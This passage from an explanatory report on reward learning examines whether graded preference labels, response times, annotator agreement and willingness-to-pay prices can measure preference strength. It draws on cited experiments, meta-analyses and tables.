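Here margins clearly beat weights, although weights were slightly better at predicting which answer in a pair had the higher score. This might help explain why weights did well on RewardBench, which measures only that kind of accuracy. The gap between comparing preferences and using the score difference is within the margin of error in the first column but more than 5 points in the second.

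The learned reward gaps still matched the true score differences only loosely. In the first experiment, the correlation was 0.29 for ordinary DPO, 0.34 with margins taken directly from the scores, and 0.36 with comparisons of preferences.

None of the strength labels in these tests came from people. Chittepu and colleagues expected people to find the judgment natural, but each one requires reading two prompts and four answers. They also used about two such judgments for every original pair. That could take human annotators far more time than adding a grade to a choice they have already made.

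### Separating strength from uncertainty

Using a fixed margin assumes that a grade means the same on every prompt. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) adjusts the loss for each prompt, because judgments on vague prompts are less reliable. In its best method, the loss is −log σ((d − m) / q), where d is the gap, m is the margin and q is a number for each prompt. A larger q makes the loss less sensitive to whether the gap is just above or just below the margin.

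To find q, they trained five preliminary models, each on four-fifths of the prompts. They checked how well each model's reward gaps on the remaining prompts matched the grades, and trained a small network to predict q from the prompt. In the best version, they also measured rewards per token, so long answers wouldn't get larger gaps just for being long.

On 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, with another reward model as judge, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way beat ordinary DPO 65.3% of the time. The win rate against DPO was 54.8% with fixed margins alone (50.6% for a 1-billion-parameter model), 56.6% with margins and the per-token correction but no learned q, and 58.9% with SimPO, which corrects for length and doesn't use grades.

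The grades therefore helped little when used as simple margins. They may have helped more through q, which the team fit using the grades. But q doesn't necessarily measure how uncertain people were. About 97% of the HelpSteer3 prompts have only one pair of answers, and Khorasani and colleagues proved that a single pair can't separate the size of a reward gap from the prompt's scale. A large q could also reflect errors by the preliminary models.

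### When "much better" means different things

The main objection to graded labels is that people use the scale differently. One annotator's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", and the labels alone don't show this difference.

Grades do contain some information. The *Llama 2* reward model for helpfulness predicted the choices of Meta's annotators more accurately when they had stated a stronger preference. It was right for 81% of pairs marked "significantly better", 68% of those marked "better", 61% of "slightly better" and 55% of "negligibly better/unsure". This doesn't show that the grades measure importance, because annotators might have given the strongest grades to the most obvious differences.

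Khorasani and colleagues tested whether one person's grades predict another's choice. They held out one annotator's vote on each HelpSteer3 pair and kept the pairs where the other annotators agreed on the winner. The held-out vote matched theirs 96% of the time when the other annotators' average grade was 1.5 or less, and 100% of the time when it was higher.

Data cleaning alone could produce this pattern, though. The HelpSteer2 team dropped pairs whose three closest grades spanned more than two points. If the HelpSteer3 team did the same, the third person could not have preferred the other answer in a pair with two grades of 3, because the third grade had to be at least 1, but could have in a pair with two grades of 1, where the third grade might be −1.

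Grades can still be useful when scales are inconsistent. Afsharrad and colleagues shifted as many as 100% of the labels by one level, and the ordered-category model's average score on RewardBench stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 on the original labels. The learned thresholds adjusted to the change. But the model used one set of thresholds for all annotators, so this is weaker evidence about annotators who differ from each other.

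Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, gave a more general argument. Suppose two papers have true qualities of 0.8 and 0.4, and each is randomly assigned to a different reviewer. A strict reviewer reports the true quality, and a lenient one adds 1. The lenient reviewer's paper always gets the higher score, so choosing the higher-scored paper is right only half the time.

Wang and Shah instead choose the higher-scored paper with a probability that grows with the score difference s:

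probability = ½ × (1 + s / (1 + s))

This rule picks the right paper 79% of the time if the lenient reviewer has the better paper (scores of 1.8 and 0.4) and 31% of the time if the lenient reviewer has the worse one (scores of 1.4 and 0.8), for an average of 55%. The rule provably always beats a coin toss, whatever the papers' qualities and however strangely each reviewer uses the scale, as long as each reviewer gives better papers higher scores. A rule must use some randomness to guarantee this.

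The gain is small, however. In a simulation with one biased reviewer, the rule made about 9% fewer errors than guessing. The rule also helps recover only the order of the papers, not how far apart they are. Wang and Shah had careful work such as peer review in mind and excluded quick crowdsourced tasks, where a person's scores may not match their own ranking. Many preference labels come from tasks that are more like quick crowdsourced tasks than peer review.

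A developer could learn separate thresholds for each annotator, so that someone who says "much better" about everything no longer has extra influence. But this would also reduce the influence of someone whose preferences really are stronger, because the labels look the same in both cases.

An annotator also gives up nothing by stating a strong preference. With weights from 1 to 3, an annotator who marks every choice "much better" has three times the influence of one who always says "slightly better". Paid annotators have little reason to exaggerate, since they usually don't care which answer wins. Users who want a chatbot to suit their own tastes do have a reason, and if they all choose the top level every time, the grades no longer show how strong their preferences are.

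## Do response times and annotator agreement reveal preference strength?

Response times can reveal preference strength when choices are short and simple, such as picking a snack. In a test on real labels for chatbot answers, however, they were no more useful than random numbers. Annotator agreement improved the reward model in that test, but it measures how widely people share a preference, not how strongly they hold it.

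Response times and annotator agreement can be collected without asking annotators how strong their preferences are. A labeling website can log response times automatically, and agreement can be calculated wherever several people have labeled the same pair.

### Why quick choices tend to be strong

Psychologists often describe choices between two options with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person comparing A and B keeps a running total of evidence, starting at zero. The total changes at an average rate μ, the utility of A minus the utility of B, but it also fluctuates randomly. The person chooses A if the total reaches the barrier at +a first, and B if it reaches the one at −a first. Cautious people have barriers farther from zero, so they decide more slowly and make fewer mistakes.

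When one option is much better, the total heads quickly for its barrier. When the options are nearly equal, the total wanders for longer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, used two formulas that follow from the model:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2aμ))

mean time = (a / μ) × tanh(aμ)

The first is the Bradley–Terry formula with a rationality coefficient of 2a. In the second, tanh(aμ) is the mean choice, counting A as +1 and B as −1. Dividing the mean choice by the mean time therefore gives

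mean choice / mean time = μ / a

The total grows by μ per unit of time on average, so its average when the person chooses is μ × mean time. At that moment the total is always +a or −a, so its average is also a × mean choice. Setting the two equal gives the formula.

The table shows what the model predicts with a = 1.

| Utility difference μ | Chance of choosing A | Mean choice | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
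| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Raising μ from 2 to 4 barely changes the choices, because people already choose A nearly every time. But it halves the mean time.

Decision time is a real cost. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model can describe someone who learns about the options at a constant cost per unit of time. The total cost falls as the preference gets stronger, so a developer who weighted labels by decision time would give a preference of 0.5 nearly four times as much weight as a preference of 4.

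### How much the time adds to a choice

Response times add the most when preferences are strong. Suppose a developer wants to estimate μ for one pair from many answers, and the model holds with a = 1. If μ is 0.5, the developer needs about 1.2 times as many answers with choices alone as with choices and times to reach the same precision. The ratio rises to about 7 if μ is 2 and about 190 if μ is 4. These ratios follow from the error formulas that Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) derived in *Preference Learning with Response Time*.

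Li and colleagues gave the example of an online shop whose users skip nearly every product it recommends. The skips look the same, but users skip faster when they like a product less. To test the idea, the team fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three earlier experiments. They then simulated how those people would answer a program that had to find their favourite option in a limited time. The program made fewer errors when it used response times.

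Their method averages repeated answers to the same question, while preference datasets usually have one label per pair. Sawarni and colleagues dealt with this by training a network to predict the mean time for each pair. In the simplest version, the loss is

(choice − reward gap × predicted time)²

Any error in the predicted time then distorts the reward. Their robust loss adds a correction based on the time the person actually took, so small prediction errors have almost no effect. They proved that for reward functions that are linear in an answer's features, the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when using choices alone, but only polynomially with their method.

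They also tried the robust loss on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 computer-generated images, and it recovered the rewards more accurately than using choices alone. But the people in this test were simulated. An existing scoring model supplied the true rewards, and the drift-diffusion model generated both the choices and the response times. The test shows that the method works if people behave like the drift-diffusion model, which is a big assumption for long texts.

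### New people and mixed crowds

A reward model trained on one group may predict another group's preferences badly. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, showed a language model a few choices made by a new person and asked it to predict the next one, without retraining the model. They proved that a simplified one-layer version, given only binary labels, gets some people's choice probabilities wrong even with unlimited examples. Dividing each averaged label by the averaged response time removes this error.

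The two experiments used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. One used simulated people, and the other used real choices and response times from 42 people. In the real data, each option gave an equal chance of getting either of two foods.

| Data | People | Accuracy without times | Accuracy with times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Similar to those in training | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Simulated | Different from those in training | 69.4% | 87.5% |
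| Real food choices, 16 examples | Similar to those in training | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Real food choices, 16 examples | Different from those in training | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Real response times helped, but much less than simulated ones did for unfamiliar people. With only four examples per person, the gain for unfamiliar people was 2.4 points.

Response times can also help when a dataset mixes people with different preferences. In an earlier example, 68% of people preferred A by 1 unit and 32% preferred B by 5. Their votes split about 50–50, even though B was better by 0.9 units on average. If everyone has a barrier of 0.5, which corresponds to the β of 1 in that example, the people who mildly prefer A take 0.23 units of time on average and the people who strongly prefer B take 0.10, so most of the quick votes are for B.

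Echenique and colleagues turned this into a method that needs only one answer from each anonymous person. It codes each choice as +1 or −1, multiplies it by a weight that depends on its response time, and averages the results. In the example, an answer after 0.10 units of time counts about seven times as much as an answer after 0.23. They proved that this average is correct for any mix of preferences when the barrier is known, and showed how to estimate an unknown barrier from the response times.

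On real choices between earlier and later rewards, the method did as well as a version that was given the barrier's value, while the error in estimates based on choices alone stopped shrinking as the data grew. But the method assumes everyone has the same barrier, so someone who clicks quickly out of habit would appear to have strong preferences.

### Ranking one annotator's comparisons by speed

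ResponseRank, a method that Kaufmann and colleagues proposed in December 2025, depends less on the exact relation between response time and preference strength. It assumes only that within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator, quicker choices tend to reflect stronger preferences. Grouping by annotator avoids comparing a slow reader's times with a fast reader's.

The method sorts the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest. It then adds an imaginary item at the bottom, the anchor, with a fixed score of zero. Each real comparison's score is its reward gap. Training adjusts the rewards to make the whole ranking as probable as possible, using a formula that fills the places from the top. The chance that a comparison takes the next place is

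exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over everything not yet placed

Suppose an annotator made one choice in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3 seconds. If the reward gaps are 1.7 for the fast choice and 0.5 for the slow one, the correct ranking has a probability of 42%. If the gaps are swapped, the probability is 17%. Training therefore favours a larger gap for the faster choice. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss would be the same in both cases.

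The anchor makes sure the model also learns which answer won, because a comparison ranks above zero only if the winner has the higher reward. When a group has only one comparison, the method is identical to Bradley–Terry, so developers can mix in labels without recorded response times.

Kaufmann and colleagues introduced the Pearson distance correlation to measure how well a model has learned preference strength. It correlates the true and predicted sizes of the utility difference across random pairs of items, ignoring which item is better. A value of 0 means the model has learned nothing about strength, and 1 means it has learned the sizes perfectly, up to scale. Computing it exactly requires the true utilities, which are known only in artificial data.

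The team therefore began with artificial data, using 50 training comparisons with simulated response times in each run. To imitate fast and slow annotators, they split the comparisons into five groups and multiplied each group's times by a random factor. The table shows averages over 100 runs.

| How the simulated people chose | Correlation, Bradley–Terry | Correlation, ResponseRank | Accuracy, Bradley–Terry | Accuracy, ResponseRank |
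|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without mistakes | 0.53 | 0.67 | 77.7% | 82.1% |
| Bradley–Terry choices, noisy times | 0.53 | 0.68 | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 0.50 | 0.56 | 76.3% | 77.7% |

ResponseRank matched the ordinary model's performance with 61–83% of the data. The gain was smallest with the drift-diffusion model, where the response times were noisiest. When the team ranked all the comparisons together instead of separating them by annotator, the correlation fell to between 0.33 and 0.42, worse than ignoring response times.

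They also trained simulated robots and a simulated car, using the true difference in reward as the strength signal. ResponseRank led to better final performance in three of four tasks, but with only five runs per task, most differences were within the margin of error.

### A test on real annotations

MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers, each labeled by four people. It records how long each annotation took and whether the preference was "slight" or "clear". Kaufmann and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on one randomly chosen label per pair, and used different signals to rank the comparisons. They tested the models on RewardBench 2 and averaged the scores over 30 runs.

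| Signal used to rank comparisons | RewardBench 2 score | Difference from Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 | – |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 | +3.0 |
| Stated strength | 53.2 | +0.6 |
| Response time | 47.2 | −5.4 |
| Random order | 47.7 | −4.9 |

Annotator agreement clearly helped. The gain from stated strength could easily be due to chance (p = 0.414), partly because a third of the comparisons had no partner with a different grade and so provided no information about strength. Ranking by response time did no better than ranking at random, and both were worse than using no strength signal.

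One likely reason is that the recorded times covered much more than the choice. Annotators also rated helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, stated how strong their preference was, and gave reasons. An annotator with a strong preference might choose in seconds and then spend minutes explaining the choice.

Response times also depend on how long the texts take to read. Within one annotator's work, the correlation between response time and text length was typically 0.47. The correlation between response time and agreement was only −0.08, where a negative number means that quicker choices had more agreement. Comparing only texts of similar length weakened this correlation to −0.05. Agreement is an imperfect stand-in for preference strength, so the times could still hold information about how much each annotator cared. But using them didn't improve the reward model's RewardBench 2 scores.

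Some of the fastest annotators may have been careless, in which case the method would have treated their worst labels as their strongest preferences. Annotators could also speed up deliberately if they knew quick answers counted for more.

A fairer test would use short answers, ask only for a choice, and start timing once people had finished reading. Echenique and colleagues say that standard datasets for training language models don't record response times, and they argue that the datasets should.

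### What agreement measures

The MultiPref test gave agreement an advantage, because the agreement score used all four labels on each pair while the ordinary model used only one. The model using agreement matched the ordinary model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs, but at four labels per pair it used about 2.8 times as many labels in total. Kaufmann and colleagues presented agreement as a demonstration of what a good strength signal could do.

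The gain also depended on how they used the agreement scores. When they turned the same scores into soft labels for the Bradley–Terry loss, it was only 0.5 points, which could be chance.

Their agreement score also included how strongly annotators said they preferred an answer. They counted a "clear" preference as 1 and a "slight" one as 0.5, subtracted votes for the other answer, and divided the total by four.

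| Votes | Agreement score |
|---|---|
| Four clear votes for A | 1 |
| Four slight votes for A | 0.5 |
| Three clear votes for A, one clear vote for B | 0.5 |
| Three slight votes for A, one clear vote for B | 0.125 |

The second and third rows have the same score, although nobody in the second has a strong preference and everybody in the third does.

If the annotators all want the same thing and disagree only by mistake, four people's votes are like four votes from one person. More agreement then suggests a stronger preference, although annotators can also all vote against a response for an obvious spelling mistake that they care little about. If they want different things, the share of votes mostly shows how many people prefer each response.

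Agreement also depends on who the annotators are. In the earlier college chatbot example, four annotators from well-off families could all slightly prefer the answer that leaves out the Pell Grant. They would agree completely, no matter how much other students needed the money.

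## How accurately does willingness to pay measure strength?

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up, usually in money, to get an improvement. It tends to rank one person's preferences correctly, but it measures how much stronger one is than another less reliably. People who only imagine paying usually overstate what they would really pay, and they overstate it more for some items than for others. Even real bids can depend on an irrelevant number the bidder has just seen.

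Willingness to pay is attractive for reward learning because a price means the same thing on every prompt. If someone would pay up to $6 for a corrected medical answer and $2 for a better style, the correction is worth three times as much to that person. The two answers don't have to appear side by side, as they do when annotators directly compare the strength of two preferences.

### Asking, choosing and buying

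*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) sorts the methods by whether people really have to pay, and by whether they name a price themselves or the researcher infers it from their choices.

The simplest method is to ask people for the most they would pay. Another is to name a price and ask whether they would pay it. Economists often use this second format to value things nobody sells, such as cleaner rivers, by asking people to vote on a policy that would raise their taxes by a stated amount. One vote shows only whether a person's willingness to pay is above or below that amount. Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) point out that this format dominates the field even though it yields little information and can give imprecise estimates.

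Researchers get more from yes/no answers by showing different prices to different people and fitting a curve:

log-odds of yes = a − b × price

WTP is the price at which yes and no are equally likely, which is a / b. If a = 3 and b = 0.5, WTP is $6.

This is the Bradley–Terry model, with keeping the money as one of the two options. Here a is the rationality coefficient times the utility of the good, and b is the same coefficient times the utility of a dollar. The coefficient cancels when you divide a by b to get WTP. Someone half as consistent would have a = 1.5 and b = 0.25, but the same WTP of $6. Prices could therefore solve a problem with binary labels, which make people who judge code more consistently than poetry seem to care more about code.

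In conjoint analysis, people repeatedly choose among products with different features and prices, or choose to buy nothing. From these choices, researchers estimate how much utility each feature adds and each dollar of price takes away. Willingness to pay for a product is the highest price at which buying it still gives more utility than buying nothing.

All these questions can be hypothetical. To give choices in a conjoint study real consequences, researchers can pick one of a person's choices at random and carry it out. They can also sell the product. A sale at a fixed price shows only that the buyer valued the product at that price or more, so researchers who want an exact figure often use a Vickrey auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

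### The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism

The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) mechanism measures one person's willingness to pay without any rival bidders. The person states a bid, then a random device draws a price. The person must buy at that price if it is no higher than the bid, and otherwise there is no sale. The bid affects whether the person buys, but not how much they pay.

Suppose a notebook is worth $4 to Maya. The table shows what she gains or loses with three different bids.

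| Price drawn | Bid of $2 | Bid of $4 | Bid of $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | +$3 | +$3 | +$3 |
| $3 | 0 | +$1 | +$1 |
| $5 | 0 | 0 | −$1 |
| $7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she bids $6, she could pay $5 for a notebook that is worth $4 to her. If she bids $2, she could miss the chance to buy it for $3. A bid of $4 is never worse than any other bid, whatever the price turns out to be.

The incentive to bid precisely is weak, though. If every price from $0 to $10 is equally likely, Maya gains 80 cents on average by bidding her true value of $4, only 5 cents less by bidding $5, and 20 cents less by bidding $6.

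People also misunderstand the rules. Cason and Plott (2012), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, used the mechanism to measure the value of a card that participants could exchange for $2. The right answer was $2, but the mechanism didn't produce it. They concluded that some participants had misunderstood the task, and that such mistakes can look like unusual preferences.

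People may mistake the mechanism for an auction where the winner pays their own bid. Bidding your full value would then leave you with no gain, so it would make sense to bid less. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) broadly replicated the original results, but found that this misunderstanding couldn't also explain people's choices in closely related tasks. The errors seem real, but their cause is less clear.

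### How much do people overstate?

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. Researchers usually express it as the stated amount divided by the amount paid, so a ratio of 1.5 means people overstated by 50%. Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, have estimated this ratio.

In 2001, List and Gallet found that people overstated their willingness to pay by a factor of about three. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) reports an average ratio of stated to actual values of 2.60, but half of the ratios were 1.35 or lower. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar pattern in a much larger collection.

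| Meta-analysis | Goods | Evidence | Average ratio | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | Private and public | 29 studies, 58 ratios | About 3 | – |
| Murphy and colleagues | Private and public | 28 studies, 83 ratios | 2.60 | 1.35 |
| Atozou and colleagues | Private and public | 87 studies, 462 ratios | 2.11 | 1.41 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | Private only | 77 studies, 115 ratios | 1.21 | – |

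A few extreme results explain much of the difference between the averages and the medians. The highest ratio in the 2005 analysis was 25, and the lowest was 0.76. For a typical experiment, an overstatement of 20–40% is a better guess than a factor of two or three.

The teams also included different experiments. In a working paper with the same title, Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2003) rechecked List and Gallet's data and found two ratios above 25, both from one study. That study had used an open-ended question for the hypothetical values and an auction for the real ones, so the ratios reflected both hypothetical bias and the change in method. Murphy, Allen and colleagues limited their own analysis to experiments that used the same method for both values.

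The experiments also differ in whether they tried to reduce the bias. Some researchers use "cheap talk", a script warning participants that people tend to overstate what they would pay. Others ask participants how sure they are, and count an unsure yes as a no. In the data that Atozou and colleagues collected, the average ratio was 1.42 with such corrections and 2.52 without them. Using a statistical model, they estimate that cheap talk lowers the ratio by about 25% and adjusting for certainty lowers it by about 47%.

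The evidence is less clear on whether the type of good matters. A private good, such as a box of chocolates, benefits its buyer, while a public good, such as a clean river, benefits many people at once. People might overstate less for private goods because they have more practice at buying them. List and Gallet found that they do, and Murphy and colleagues found weak evidence for it, but another meta-analysis found the opposite. Atozou and colleagues found no significant direct effect, and their median ratios were almost the same, at 1.41 for private goods and 1.39 for public ones. Schmidt and Bijmolt's focus on consumer goods therefore may not explain why they got the lowest average.

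Schmidt and Bijmolt found that conjoint analysis and similar methods overstated WTP by about 10 percentage points more than direct questions did, although marketing textbooks often recommend conjoint analysis because choosing among products is more like shopping. In the 2005 meta-analysis, however, choice-based formats had less bias than the others. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the 2005 analysis counted yes/no questions as choices and Schmidt and Bijmolt counted them as direct questions.

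### When overstatement cancels out

Overstating willingness to pay by a constant factor doesn't harm a reward model, because doubling every reward doesn't change which model scores higher. In RLHF, doubling the rewards would make the drift penalty relatively weaker, but the developer can double the penalty too. The overstatement would matter only if the developer compared the prices with a real cost, for example to decide whether an improvement is worth the extra computing it needs.

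If each labeler overstates by a different factor, each person's prices stay in proportion to each other. But people who exaggerate gain influence over the total, as they do with graded labels. People with more money also gain influence.

Overstatement is most serious when it varies by item for the same person. Murphy and colleagues found that the bias grows with the stated amount. They estimate that someone who says $10 would pay about $10, while someone who says $32.50 would pay about half that.

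Suppose model A is better than model B on one prompt, and users say this advantage is worth $32.50. B is better on two other prompts, and users say its advantage is worth $10 on each. The stated prices favour A by $32.50 to $20, but if the estimates are right, the real values favour B by $20 to $16.25.

The exact figures are uncertain. In the team's simplest statistical model, the ratio was already 1.84 at a stated $7.18, and it rose to 2.59 at $26.55. Some of the rise might also come from random error, because the highest stated amounts are more likely to be overstated by error. But Schmidt and Bijmolt also found a larger bias for more expensive products. They had expected this because people can ignore their budgets in a survey, which matters more for expensive products.

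The direction of the bias can also change. For example, Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues report in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* that most studies find surveys put a lower value on saving travel time than people's real behaviour does. Dividing every stated price by the same number would therefore make some errors worse. Methods for reducing the bias could also create uneven errors, since Atozou and colleagues found that they work better for private goods than for public ones.

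### Prices that ignore quantity

The prices people state can also fail to reflect large differences in what they would get for their money. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992), visitors to two shopping malls read about wild birds dying in ponds of waste oil, then stated the most their household would pay, through higher prices, to cover the ponds with nets. Each person read one of three versions, in which the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds.

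| Birds saved | Average WTP | Median WTP | Average WTP per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

The differences between the three groups were not statistically significant. Individual answers varied so much that the survey could have missed a difference of $20 or $30, but it would have detected anything close to a hundredfold increase.

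Exxon paid for the research after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, when it expected to face damage claims based on surveys like this one. The researchers said Exxon had not influenced their choice of topics or methods. They left out 29% of the answers, mostly because people refused to name a price or objected to the question, but cleaning the data in other ways didn't change the conclusion.

People may have been stating a general wish to protect birds and barely considered how many birds were involved. The same could happen if different annotators priced different corrections to chatbot answers. One might offer $2 to fix an answer with one false statement, and another might offer $2 to fix an answer with ten. A reward model trained on these prices would learn that the nine extra errors don't matter.

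Ignoring quantity makes large differences look too small, while overstatement that grows with the amount makes them look too big. These errors won't reliably cancel out, because the first depends on the size of the improvement and the second on the size of the price.

### Arbitrary starting points

Real payment removes hypothetical bias, but some other errors remain. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003), 55 business students first said whether they would buy each of six products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay for each. The sales were real, and the researchers used the BDM mechanism for the stated prices.

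Students with high social security numbers bid much more for a keyboard than students with low ones, although the numbers have nothing to do with the keyboard's value. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. The table compares the fifth of the students with the lowest numbers to the fifth with the highest.

| Product | Average bid, lowest numbers | Average bid, highest numbers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
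| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | 3.0 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 3.5 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | 3.2 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | 3.2 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | 2.3 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | 2.2 |

The order of similar products hardly changed. More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball, and the rare wine above the average one. Both groups also valued the rare wine at about 1.35 times as much as the average wine. The ratios were less stable across different kinds of product. One group valued the keyboard at 1.7 times as much as the chocolates, and the other at 2.7 times as much. With only about 11 students in each group, some of that difference could be chance.

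Each student had the same anchor for all six products, so the anchor mostly scaled all of that student's prices up or down together. A developer could remove most of the effect by dividing each person's prices by their own average, but this would also remove any real difference in how much people care. Learning separate thresholds for each annotator's grades has the same drawback.

Anchors that change from one question to the next would be worse, because they would distort the gaps between one person's answers. For example, if a labeling website showed a suggested price next to each chatbot response, labelers might follow the suggestions. Later experiments have generally found weaker anchoring than this one, and some have found none, so a factor of three is probably close to the worst case.

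### Buying and selling prices

People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. In a 1990 experiment, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave some students a mug and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it. A second group stated the most they would pay for the same mug. A third group had no mug and decided, at each possible price, whether they would rather receive the mug or the money. The median values were $7.12 for the sellers, $2.87 for the buyers and $3.12 for the third group.

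The sellers and the third group faced the same choice between leaving with a mug and leaving with cash. The difference therefore seems to come from already owning the mug rather than from having to spend money.

Cason and Plott's findings raised the possibility that such gaps come from misunderstanding the BDM mechanism. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014) tested this by checking whether participants could work out their payoffs and correctly price an item with a known cash value. The gap remained among participants who passed both checks, so misunderstanding isn't needed to produce it, though it might make the gap larger in some experiments.

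A developer could run into this problem by asking users what they would pay to gain one chatbot feature and what they would accept to lose another. With a gap as large as the one for the mugs, the second feature would look about 2.5 times as valuable even if users cared equally about both. Asking every question in the same direction avoids this, as long as users don't think they already have some of the improvements.

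### Testing prices when nobody knows the true value

Economists can't directly observe what a clean river is worth to someone, so they check whether stated values follow the patterns that real values should. Fewer people should agree to pay as the price rises. A larger amount of something good should be worth at least as much as a smaller amount contained in it. Willingness to pay should also rise with income.

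*Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, October 2026) used these tests as the basis for an experiment on six language models. The experiment matters for reward learning because developers often use language models in place of human annotators. The models received the text of a published survey about water quality in American rivers and advised a household with a stated income on whether to vote for a policy. The policies varied in how much they would improve the water, which area they would cover, and how much tax the household would pay each year for five years, from $20 to $3,000. The experiment produced 16,200 votes.

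Two of the older models failed the most basic test, which is whether their votes respond to price. At an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes every time in the first round, whatever the tax, and GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at $3,000 a year. The two newest models did respond to price. At $3,000, Claude Sonnet 5 never voted yes, and GPT-5.6 Terra voted yes 8% of the time.

In the tests of quantity, nearly every result passed when a policy brought a greater improvement to the same area. But in five of the eight comparisons that Alexander and Kling could score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, the models put a lower value on cleaning up a whole region than on cleaning up the part where the household lived. The two newest models passed all of theirs. No model's WTP fell as income rose, although many comparisons passed only because the values were above the $3,000 limit.

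The newest models passed the tests, but their estimates were still on average about four times the human ones for Sonnet 5 and six times for Terra. The factor also varied, whereas a constant one would be harmless. The table shows some of the estimates for a household income of $75,000.

| Improvement | People | Claude Sonnet 5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local area, water quality up one level everywhere | $316 | $1,155 | 3.7 |
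| Local area, worst water raised to Level 3 | $217 | $1,220 | 5.6 |
| Distant area, water quality up one level everywhere | $165 | $462 | 2.8 |
| Whole region, water quality up one level everywhere | $300 | $1,463 | 4.9 |

The human figures are also survey estimates rather than true values, and they vary little with area. People valued the whole region at slightly less than their local area, although the region is roughly 25 times as large and includes their home. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the comparison is approximate because local areas vary in size.

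The wording of the question also changed the models' answers. When asked for the highest acceptable tax, Haiku gave median answers between $575 and $1,650, even though it had voted yes at $3,000 every time. Letting it reason before naming a figure made its answers 2.8 times as high.

Willingness-to-pay values can pass all these tests and still be wrong. Ariely and colleagues cited a 1962 argument that even shoppers who chose at random from what they could afford would buy less of a product as its price rose. Students in their own experiment gave higher prices for better products, but the overall level of those prices depended on the students' social security numbers. A language model could also pass the tests by applying a simple rule, such as offering a fixed share of income and reducing it for distance.

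A stronger test would compare stated prices with real payments. Researchers can do this with people, but Alexander and Kling could not do it with the models, because models don't make real payments.

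## What happened when annotators priced improvements in chatbot answers?

The prices helped in a small test but made little clear difference in a full training run. Five labelers looked at more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot answers and stated how much getting the better answer instead of the worse one would be worth to them, though nobody paid these prices. In the small test, adding up a labeler's prices identified that labeler's preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for counting wins. When the prices were used to train a chatbot, most of the gains were a few percentage points and could be due to chance.

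### Collecting the prices

Whitfill and Slocum published the dataset, CardinalPrefs, in August 2025 in the same paper as their impossibility theorem. They hired undergraduates and freelancers with experience labeling chatbot answers. Labelers put the better answer on top and typed the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the worse one. According to the instructions, at any higher amount they should prefer to keep the money and take the worse answer.

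Annotators took 6–10% longer per label when they also stated a price, so a fixed budget would buy about 6–9% fewer labels. Asking people to compare two preferences costs much more.

This feedback was priced but not costly, because the labelers earned about $15 an hour and gave up nothing by typing a larger number. Whitfill and Slocum considered real payments ideal but difficult to arrange for language models. They also argued that hypothetical and real prices usually don't differ much, citing the 2005 meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues. But in that analysis, hypothetical prices overstated real ones by more as the amounts grew, which would distort trade-offs between prompts.

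The labelers could earn bonuses for accuracy, measured by how well their labels agreed with others'. This encourages care but also rewards guessing what other people would say. Agreement was about 67% on a small set of shared pairs. In the training data, each pair had only one labeler, so there is no way to check whether two people would price the same improvement similarly.

The numbers are also in mixed units. Whitfill and Slocum tried several versions of the question, including one that set the value of a reference improvement at 1 and asked for every other value relative to it. They kept both the dollar answers and the relative ones to make the dataset larger, so a 3 can mean three dollars or three times the value of the reference improvement.

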